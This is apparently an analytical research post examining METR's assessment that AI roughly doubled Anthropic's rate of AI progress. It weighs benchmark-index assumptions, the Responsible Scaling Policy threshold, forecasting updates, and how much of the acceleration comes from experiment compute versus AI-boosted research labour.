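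That assumption matters because AECI points have no natural unit. Suppose three models released a year apart score 120, 135 and 165, so the second year's gain is twice the first. Another assumption about difficulty might place the hardest tasks closer together and give the third model 153 for the same answers. The models keep their order, but the second gain is now only 1.2 times the first. Anthropic's newest models are close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, so their scores depend on the few tasks that remain hard.

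Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9x to 1.4x, and METR considers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean 1.9x exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the 1.4x estimate could be misleading. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would also make the later pace look more impressive.

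The AECI alone therefore does not establish METR's judgement of "about twice", which most but not all of the team reached after also seeing the redacted evidence. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily graded answers. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR training compute figures for each domain, so METR could check directly whether that growth had sped up.

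If the AECI behaves like the public index, where a log point of training compute adds about 6.5 points, compute growth would have to rise by roughly 2.1 log points a year to produce an extra 14 points a year. If a company's training runs had been growing 4x a year, they would have had to start growing more than 30x a year, which would be hard to miss in the company's own records.

This rules out a lasting acceleration in the size of training runs, but dprkay points out that it may not rule out one unusually large run. It also does not cover experiment compute, which laboratories can increase without training larger models.

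METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. The AI assistants available then were probably too weak to have caused the speedup alone. Under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, staff would have had to be about 4.7 times as productive to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. Even in February 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 made them only 2 times as productive.

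METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, meaning the progress beyond the old pace. On that estimate, about 15 of the 29 points a year match the old pace, 11 come from AI and 3 come from other causes. AI would then produce a little under 40% of all current progress, and without its help the company would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

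If METR is right, the slope of the AECI chart stayed roughly the same even though its cause changed. The Jones model allows this, because the effect of a one-off improvement in methods fades, and growing help from AI could have replaced it. But the chart can't confirm that the cause changed. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, says that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

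In the public interview evidence, Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counts two researchers who mentioned hiring among the eleven quoted, and cites another who favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if the workforce grew faster than before, or if the new recruits were unusually good.

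At this stage, AI contributed mainly by helping people. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that this might change.

#### A late arrival of reasoning models

The acceleration also resembles the industry's speed-up in 2024, which AI almost certainly did not cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes by a LessWrong writer, argues that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose reasoning models took the top scores in the index. Anthropic's scores showed no such change that year. Its trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and this is visible in the public index without any internal models.

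Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at different times. If the frontier had sped up first because of reasoning models and again because of AI systems doing research, we might expect it to be moving at four times its original pace, but it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

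This is a serious objection because METR compares Anthropic with its own past. A laboratory that adopts a powerful method late will show a large acceleration relative to its own record, whether or not AI helps its researchers. The faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't settle the question, since reasoning models' scores also rose steadily across the industry for two years after their introduction.

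METR already says that non-AI factors played a large role in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. METR saw internal measures of reinforcement learning that could help separate the two explanations. Readers who haven't seen that evidence have good reason to accept that Anthropic sped up, but much less reason to accept the 80% figure.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

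Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" comes from the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold once it observes or expects progress at twice its fastest earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

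The private version of that report was more cautious. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is reasonable because the public wording would also have fit 1.3x, and no available method can distinguish 1.97x from 2x.

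METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its review of the February risk report, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses that possibility.

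Cotra reads the new assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The evidence fits either view, because even if the AECI method is exactly right, the 95% interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

The baseline adds to the uncertainty because METR compared recent progress with an average over nineteen months, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic had sustained 18 points a year for part of that period, for example, 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast.

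The two conditions also allow different readings of AI's role. If overall progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. That would not meet a rule requiring AI alone to double progress. The wording Cotra reports requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, which is much easier to meet.

### What a doubling would require of researchers

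The previous section started with estimates of how productive Anthropic's staff were and calculated the effect on progress. Cotra does the calculation in reverse, starting with a doubling of overall progress.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference. Let s be software's share of progress before the acceleration and x the factor by which software progress speeds up. Then

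s·x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

The value of x is 2.5 if software supplies two-thirds of progress and 3 if it supplies half. Cotra suggests a factor of about 2.5 to 3 but uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra converts the speedup in software progress into an uplift in researchers' labour by assuming a Cobb-Douglas form in which labour and experiment compute have equal weight. If AI multiplies labour by L and leaves experiment compute unchanged, software progress speeds up by a factor of L^0.5. Speeding up software progress by 2x to 3x therefore requires a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

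That is enough to double progress at first, but AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift may be around 10x, though it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

The Jones model gives a sense of how quickly the requirement grows. Set λ and β to 1, as in the first examples, and suppose that software progress was steady at g₀ before AI helped. People and experiments then supply effort growing at g₀ a year. Holding progress at x·g₀ requires total effort to grow at x·g₀, so AI's multiplier on total effort has to grow at (x − 1)·g₀. Since labour has a weight of one half, the labour uplift has to grow twice as fast as that:

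L(t) = x² · e^(2(x−1)·g₀·t)

The table uses a g₀ of 1.0 log point a year.

| Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift at the start | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 7x | 11x |
| 2.5x | 6x | 13x | 28x |
| 3x | 9x | 24x | 67x |

Cotra's figure of 10x is consistent with AI having doubled the pace of software progress for about half a year, or having sped it up by 2.5x for about two months. An acceleration of 3x lasting six months would require a gain that nobody at Anthropic has reported. The required gain would grow more slowly if the difficulty of finding ideas rose more slowly than this example assumes.

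Cotra notes that 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October. This agreement deserves limited weight because the 12x came from informal polls on the company's internal chat, where staff voted with emoji reactions. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Greenblatt had thought the true gain from Mythos was far below the 4x that staff reported in March, and the October polls could be too high for the same reasons.

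The calculation also depends on the weights. If labour's weight is 0.33, as in the estimate from OpenAI's budget, speeding up software progress by 2.5x takes an initial labour uplift of about 16x instead of 6x. The inference therefore shows what else we have to believe if AI has doubled overall progress, but it can't confirm METR's result. Someone who thinks researchers have become only three times as productive should either doubt that AI caused the doubling or give labour a larger weight.

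The 10x figure is a serial labour acceleration in Greenblatt's sense, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring more people, no matter how many.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7x

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's two judgements to estimate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The judgements were that progress is at about twice its historical rate and that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

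One way to reach that figure is to treat the causes as factors that multiply together. The 80% then applies to the logarithm of the acceleration:

2^0.8 = 1.74

Other causes contribute the remaining factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. Splitting the extra progress additively, as in the earlier example with AECI points, gives 1 + 0.8, or 1.8x. If we start with the measured 1.9x instead of 2x, both methods give about 1.7x.

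The choice of method affects the result much less than METR's inputs do. At 1.3x, the lower figure that METR would not find surprising, the same formula gives an AI contribution of 1.2x. At 3x, it gives 2.4x. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its contribution would be 1.4x.

An acceleration of 1.7x was far above what the group had expected. Less than three months earlier, it had published forecasts from a model of how AI speeds up research. Even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x in November 2026. The estimate is also about five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also expected less, a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x during the year.

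The surprise is partly due to the recent rate of change. In some calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May. Under Greenblatt's formula, going from 1.2x to 1.7x means the labour uplift rose from about 1.6x to 3.7x in six months, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Lifland and colleagues infer that recent ECI points must have added more to research productivity than earlier ones. They tried changing their model's parameters and structure to explain its error, but reached no firm conclusion.

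The group then kept only the runs of its model that matched the new estimate. In these runs, the median arrival date for AI systems able to replace the best human AI researchers is February 2027. Requiring the runs to match 1.2x in May as well pushes the date back, because it rules out many runs in which AI's contribution grows even faster. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the new forecasts, so they don't provide independent support for it, and if the 80% figure is wrong, the forecasts will be off too.

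Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the more moderate conclusion that the speed-up makes AI progress more likely to keep accelerating once AI does all the research. If AI caused most of the speed-up, better models have increased research labour more than Davidson expected. If it did not, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which points to a higher return to research (r). However, a temporary gain from reinforcement learning need not mean that r will stay high.

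Davidson also argues that doubling progress through labour alone would contradict the strongest theories of compute bottlenecks, in which extra researchers achieve little without more chips. Bottlenecks could still appear later, though Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson assumes that compute growth had not accelerated, but Tadepalli objects that Anthropic probably expanded its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive.

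## How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration and credited AI with about 80% of it. On 28 November 2026, Tadepalli objected that this estimate leaves out experiment compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy them more chips for their experiments. Counting the extra chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

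### Why more productive researchers need more chips

Tadepalli uses the formula that Redwood Research published for Mythos Preview:

s = L^0.55 · E^0.45

Here s is the speed of software progress, L is research labour from people or AI, and E is experiment compute. Suppose a unit of progress is worth v to the laboratory and a unit of experiment compute costs p. The laboratory keeps adding compute until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

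0.45 · v · (L/E)^0.55 = p

If v and p don't change, L/E can't change either. So when AI multiplies L by K, the laboratory also multiplies E by K, and software progress speeds up by

K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. This attributes 44% of the acceleration (0.8 × 0.55) to AI, 36% (0.8 × 0.45) to compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes. If overall progress has doubled, AI's contribution is then 1.36x (2^0.44) instead of 1.74x (2^0.8).

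The argument holds only if the research budget can grow. If the budget were fixed, 45% of it would go to compute under this formula whatever K is, so E would stay the same. Anthropic could certainly increase its budget in 2026. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

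The objection also implies that researchers needed a smaller productivity gain to produce the acceleration. Cotra's figure of 4x to 9x is for a laboratory whose compute grows no faster than before. If experiment compute rises in step with labour, a gain of 2x to 3x is enough. Kwa's estimate from merged code, about 2.5x, falls in that range, but the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October is far above it.

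### What METR said about experiment compute

Barlark reports that Tadepalli found only two statements by METR that bear on research compute's role in the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, and it said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks the second statement is true because Anthropic can scale up its experiment compute.

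We can't tell from either statement how fast experiment compute grew. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for only a minority of R&D compute spending.

METR may have seen data on experiment compute that it could not publish. The list of internal data that Mowshowitz quotes doesn't include any, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, where such figures would probably appear. Their absence from the public version is therefore weak evidence about whether METR saw them. Bot Mutiny notes that METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its compute.

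The interviews do suggest that compute mattered. One researcher, quoted by Barlark, described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said that AI let people try many more experiments at once, which takes more chips unless the experiments get smaller. But the first remark also counts against a full K-for-K expansion. If compute had grown as fast as effective labour, it should have been no scarcer relative to labour than before. The shift in the bottleneck from code to compute probably means that labour grew faster.

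### How far the assumptions have to bend

Tadepalli tests how wrong the assumptions would have to be for AI to get 80% after all.

The price of compute is the weakest assumption, and Tadepalli concedes that a constant marginal cost is probably unrealistic. Anthropic can get more experiment compute by buying chips or by taking them from training and from customers, and either gets more expensive as it goes on. Suppose the marginal cost is proportional to E^η. The laboratory then raises E by only K^(0.55/(0.55+η)), and AI's share of the gain from labour and compute together is

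(0.55 + η) / (1 + η)

The estimate is the original 55% when η is 0 and reaches 80% when η is 1.25, meaning the marginal cost rises 2.4x each time experiment compute doubles. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's own figure for that rise is about 2.5x.

This 80% is AI's share of the acceleration that AI and experiment compute produced together, which is not quite the same as METR's 80%. The 44% is a share of the whole acceleration, including the fifth that came from other causes. AI could account for 80% of the whole only if experiment compute had contributed nothing. The fair comparison is between 55% and 80% of the joint gain, or between 44% and 64% of the whole acceleration.

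Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips to research. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration if the company had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories weren't thinking about compute allocation every month. That's plausible, but reallocation can at most give research all the chips a company already has. OpenAI's R&D took about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute budget in 2024, so moving all the rest to research would have multiplied R&D compute by only 1.36. Any further increase requires new capacity, and the large contracts that Anthropic signed with Amazon and Google in April 2026 add it over several years.

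The third possibility is a larger exponent on labour. Barlark reports that Tadepalli rejects a 90–10 split in labour's favour as implausible. Companies spend less on research staff than on R&D compute, and if they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. If the exponent were 0.33, the value derived from OpenAI's budget, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 26%.

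Laboratories may not follow that rule. In 2025, a commenter on Whitfill and Wu's post about compute bottlenecks guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5x and doubling its chips would raise it 1.18x. This implies a labour weight of 0.71, which gives AI 57% of the acceleration. The same commenter guessed that Anthropic spent about 28 cents on wages for every dollar of research compute. The guesses about output imply that it should have spent about $2.50, roughly nine times as much. The commenter suspected that the model was wrong somewhere. For example, partnership deals may not reflect market prices for compute, and the work of training and managing new people may limit hiring more than their pay does. The reply pointed to OpenAI's 2024 figures, where the ratio of wages to research compute was 0.7, which is still far below 2.5.

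The K-for-K result also depends on constant returns, meaning that doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of software progress. If doubling both raises the speed by less than that, expanding compute contributes less. With λ at 0.75 instead of 1, AI's share of the total acceleration rises from 44% to 53%.

The table changes one assumption at a time to show where AI's share of the whole acceleration passes 50% and where its share of the joint gain reaches 80%.

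| Assumption | Tadepalli's starting point | AI gets half of the whole | AI gets 80% of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of compute | none | 1.15x | 2.4x |
| Part of the optimal adjustment completed (log scale) | all | 73% | 31% |
| Exponent on labour | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Speed-up from doubling both inputs | 2x | 1.8x | 1.4x |

As Tadepalli argues, getting back to 80% takes a large change in any single row. But quite small changes are enough to overturn the claim that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, and several of them could easily be true at once. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. If Anthropic's marginal cost rises by 30% per doubling, AI's share is 67% of the joint gain and 54% of the whole acceleration. With revenue growing so quickly, Anthropic gives up more income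 from customers for each chip it moves to research, so its true marginal cost could well rise faster than the market price.

### Can research labour replace compute?

All of this uses the Cobb-Douglas form, where the elasticity of substitution is 1. A more general formula lets it vary:

R = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, researchers might design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra labour achieves less and less without more compute, or nothing at all if σ is 0.

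Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI developers. A laboratory that minimises its costs will choose inputs so that

ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of a regression of compute per researcher on relative prices is therefore an estimate of σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, while one with σ = 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much.

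The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024, for a total of 25 company-years. Whitfill and Wu stopped at 2024 because they assumed AI added nothing to research labour before 2025. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a market research firm, and include staff who don't do research. Wages came from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rate per unit of computation for the chips each company was probably using that year.

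The figures for experiment compute are estimates, because no direct figures were available. Each estimate is the total training compute of a company's notable models for the year, multiplied by the ratio of research to training spending at OpenAI in 2024. The same ratio was used for every company and year.

The regression has two versions. The first uses experiment compute itself. The second uses the ratio of experiment compute to training compute, as a measure of how many near-frontier experiments a company can run.

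| Compute input | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Including uncertainty in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first result implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second implies that they are almost perfect complements, because its σ estimate of −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero and the model doesn't allow negative values.

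The results differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive, and wages changed much less than either. If raw compute and labour were complements, cheaper compute should have led laboratories to spend a growing share of their budgets on staff, but it didn't. In the second version, laboratories kept paying for the more expensive experiments instead of relying more on researchers, as we would expect if experiments and researchers were complements.

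Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but it changed it completely. They call this reasoning "far from airtight" and conclude, without confidence, that compute could be a major bottleneck. Both results held in a series of checks, including using only DeepMind's data, dropping 2024, and starting the sample in 2020 or 2022.

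Those checks can't make up for the missing data on experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu assume a constant ratio of experiment to training compute, which keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed. I think the two results leave σ unknown, but they do show that it matters a great deal whether a useful experiment has to grow with the frontier model.

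How to interpret METR's result depends on whether Anthropic's experiment compute also jumped. If it did, progress could have doubled even with σ close to zero, and Davidson's argument against the strongest bottleneck theories would no longer be convincing.

### The split when labour and compute are complements

If experiment compute grows at the same rate as labour, σ has little effect. The ratio between the two inputs stays the same, so their weights do too, and the split remains about 55–45. The value of σ matters more when compute grows more slowly than labour.

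Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive while experiment compute rises to twice its trend. We can calculate AI's share by adding the labour increase first and then the compute increase, or the other way round. The table uses the general formula with a = 0.55.

| σ | Speed-up in software | AI's share, labour added first | AI's share, compute added first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
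| 0 | 2.0x | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.8x | 52% | 75% | 64% |
| 1 | 2.9x | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 2.58 | 3.0x | 81% | 69% | 75% |

Only the Cobb-Douglas form gives the same answer regardless of which input is increased first. At σ = 0, increasing either input alone has no effect, so whichever is increased second appears to produce the whole gain. Averaging the two orders is still possible, but it's a convention for dividing a joint gain.

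Rising compute costs also do less to support METR's figure when the inputs are complements. In the Cobb-Douglas case, AI accounts for 85% of the joint gain if the marginal cost of compute rises fourfold with each doubling. Barlark reports that Tadepalli finds AI's share stays under 75% with complements, even with the same rise in cost. With complements, an extra chip contributes more as compute becomes scarcer, so the laboratory keeps buying despite the higher price.

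### Anthropic's compute in 2026

Experiment compute can explain part of the acceleration only if its own growth sped up.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and thinks Anthropic's is probably growing faster. Anthropic's compute spending was reportedly set to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. At that pace, spending would grow 16x a year.

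The jump looks much less unusual over a longer period. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much, about $6.5 billion, or an average of $1.6 billion a quarter. If Anthropic's spending rose from that average to $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, it grew at about 4.4x a year. Epoch AI had already estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year, so total spending shows no clear acceleration. The quantity of compute probably grew more slowly than spending, because rental prices rose and Anthropic may have paid a large premium to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

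We can't tell from total spending how much went to experiments. If research started with 60% of Anthropic's compute and the total grew 4x, a fall in its share to 40% would mean experiment compute grew 2.7x, and a rise to 75% would mean it grew 5x. Customer demand was growing extremely fast, so research's share is at least as likely to have fallen as risen.

Still, total compute limits how far Tadepalli's argument can go. If AI and the compute bought because of it accounted for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, they made overall progress 1.8x as fast. If software supplies two-thirds of progress, software progress must have become 2.2x as fast. Under full adjustment, experiment compute would then be 2.2x its old trend. If total compute stayed on trend, research's share of it would have to rise 2.2x, which is impossible if that share started above 45%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows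 where it started, but R&D used about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

A smaller expansion in experiment compute is easier to believe. If experiment compute was 1.3 times its trend level, researchers would need to be about 3.4 times as productive to speed up software by 2.2x, and AI would account for 85% of the joint gain, or 68% of the whole acceleration. This is only an illustration, but the result is much closer to METR's figure than to Tadepalli's.

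*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September 2026, gives a snapshot of how much AI R&D the company's AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. One snapshot can't show growth in R&D compute or a change in that growth. A second one, combined with total compute, would show how much R&D compute grew between the two dates. To answer Tadepalli's question, the figures would also have to separate the compute used for experiments from the compute used to run AI research assistants. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor these measures from inside the company, which could provide a series of measurements over time.

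Neither Epoch AI's estimates nor Anthropic's disclosure shows that growth in experiment compute sped up. Anthropic's scores began rising faster in October 2025, before the big compute deals of the following spring, so those deals can't have started the acceleration, though they may have helped sustain it.

### Credit for compute that AI made worth buying

Suppose the data did show a jump in experiment compute. We'd still have to decide whether AI should get the credit for it.

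An accounting split credits each input with the progress that came from its own growth. The subtraction in the Jones model, which puts experiment compute in H and AI's multiplier in u, is an accounting split, and so is Tadepalli's 44%. A causal estimate compares what happened with what would have happened without AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the chips nor the productivity gain, so AI caused the whole combined gain.

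The next table uses the full-adjustment case, in which labour and experiment compute both rise 2.2x. It excludes the one-fifth of the acceleration that had other causes.

| Situation | Labour | Experiment compute | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with compute free to respond | 2.2x | 2.2x | 2.2x | 1.8x |
| AI, with compute held to its old trend | 2.2x | 1x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
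| No AI, so no reason for extra compute | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |

Removing AI eliminates the entire acceleration, while holding back compute eliminates a little over half of it. The two effects add up to more than 100% because part of the acceleration depends on both inputs.

METR's 80% figure makes most sense as a causal judgement. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR credited AI with the effects of extra experiment compute because that compute only became useful once AI arrived. It isn't clear from METR's public statements whether it meant this. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

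Cotra's calculation of labour uplift follows the accounting reading, since it holds compute growth at its old rate. Anthropic's threshold is harder to classify because it counts acceleration caused by AI but excludes acceleration caused by faster growth in other inputs. Acceleration from compute that the company bought because of AI fits both descriptions. A company could therefore stay under the threshold by attributing its acceleration to a growing chip budget, even though AI was the reason the budget grew. The causal reading seems better for a rule meant to warn of a feedback loop, because buying chips in response to better AI is part of the loop.

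The accounting question is closer to what policymakers need when they consider limits on compute. Tadepalli argues that a large role for experiment compute strengthens the case for regulations that restrict it, and Barlark connects this to the AI Futures Project's proposed caps on R&D and training compute. But the effect of a cap depends on σ, so neither the 36% nor the 80% measures it. In the example above, holding experiment compute to its old trend leaves software progress at 1.5x in the Cobb-Douglas case, 1.4x if σ is 0.5 and 1.6x if σ is 2.58. If σ is zero, the cap stops the acceleration. If Anthropic's experiment compute never rose above trend, a cap set at the old trend would have changed nothing so far, though a tighter one still could.

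Forecasts need the causal figure for as long as better AI can keep bringing labs more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, they would have about 80% within five years. Growth in their compute would then depend much more on how fast the whole industry can build chips and data centres, and further gains in research labour could no longer increase experiments as much.
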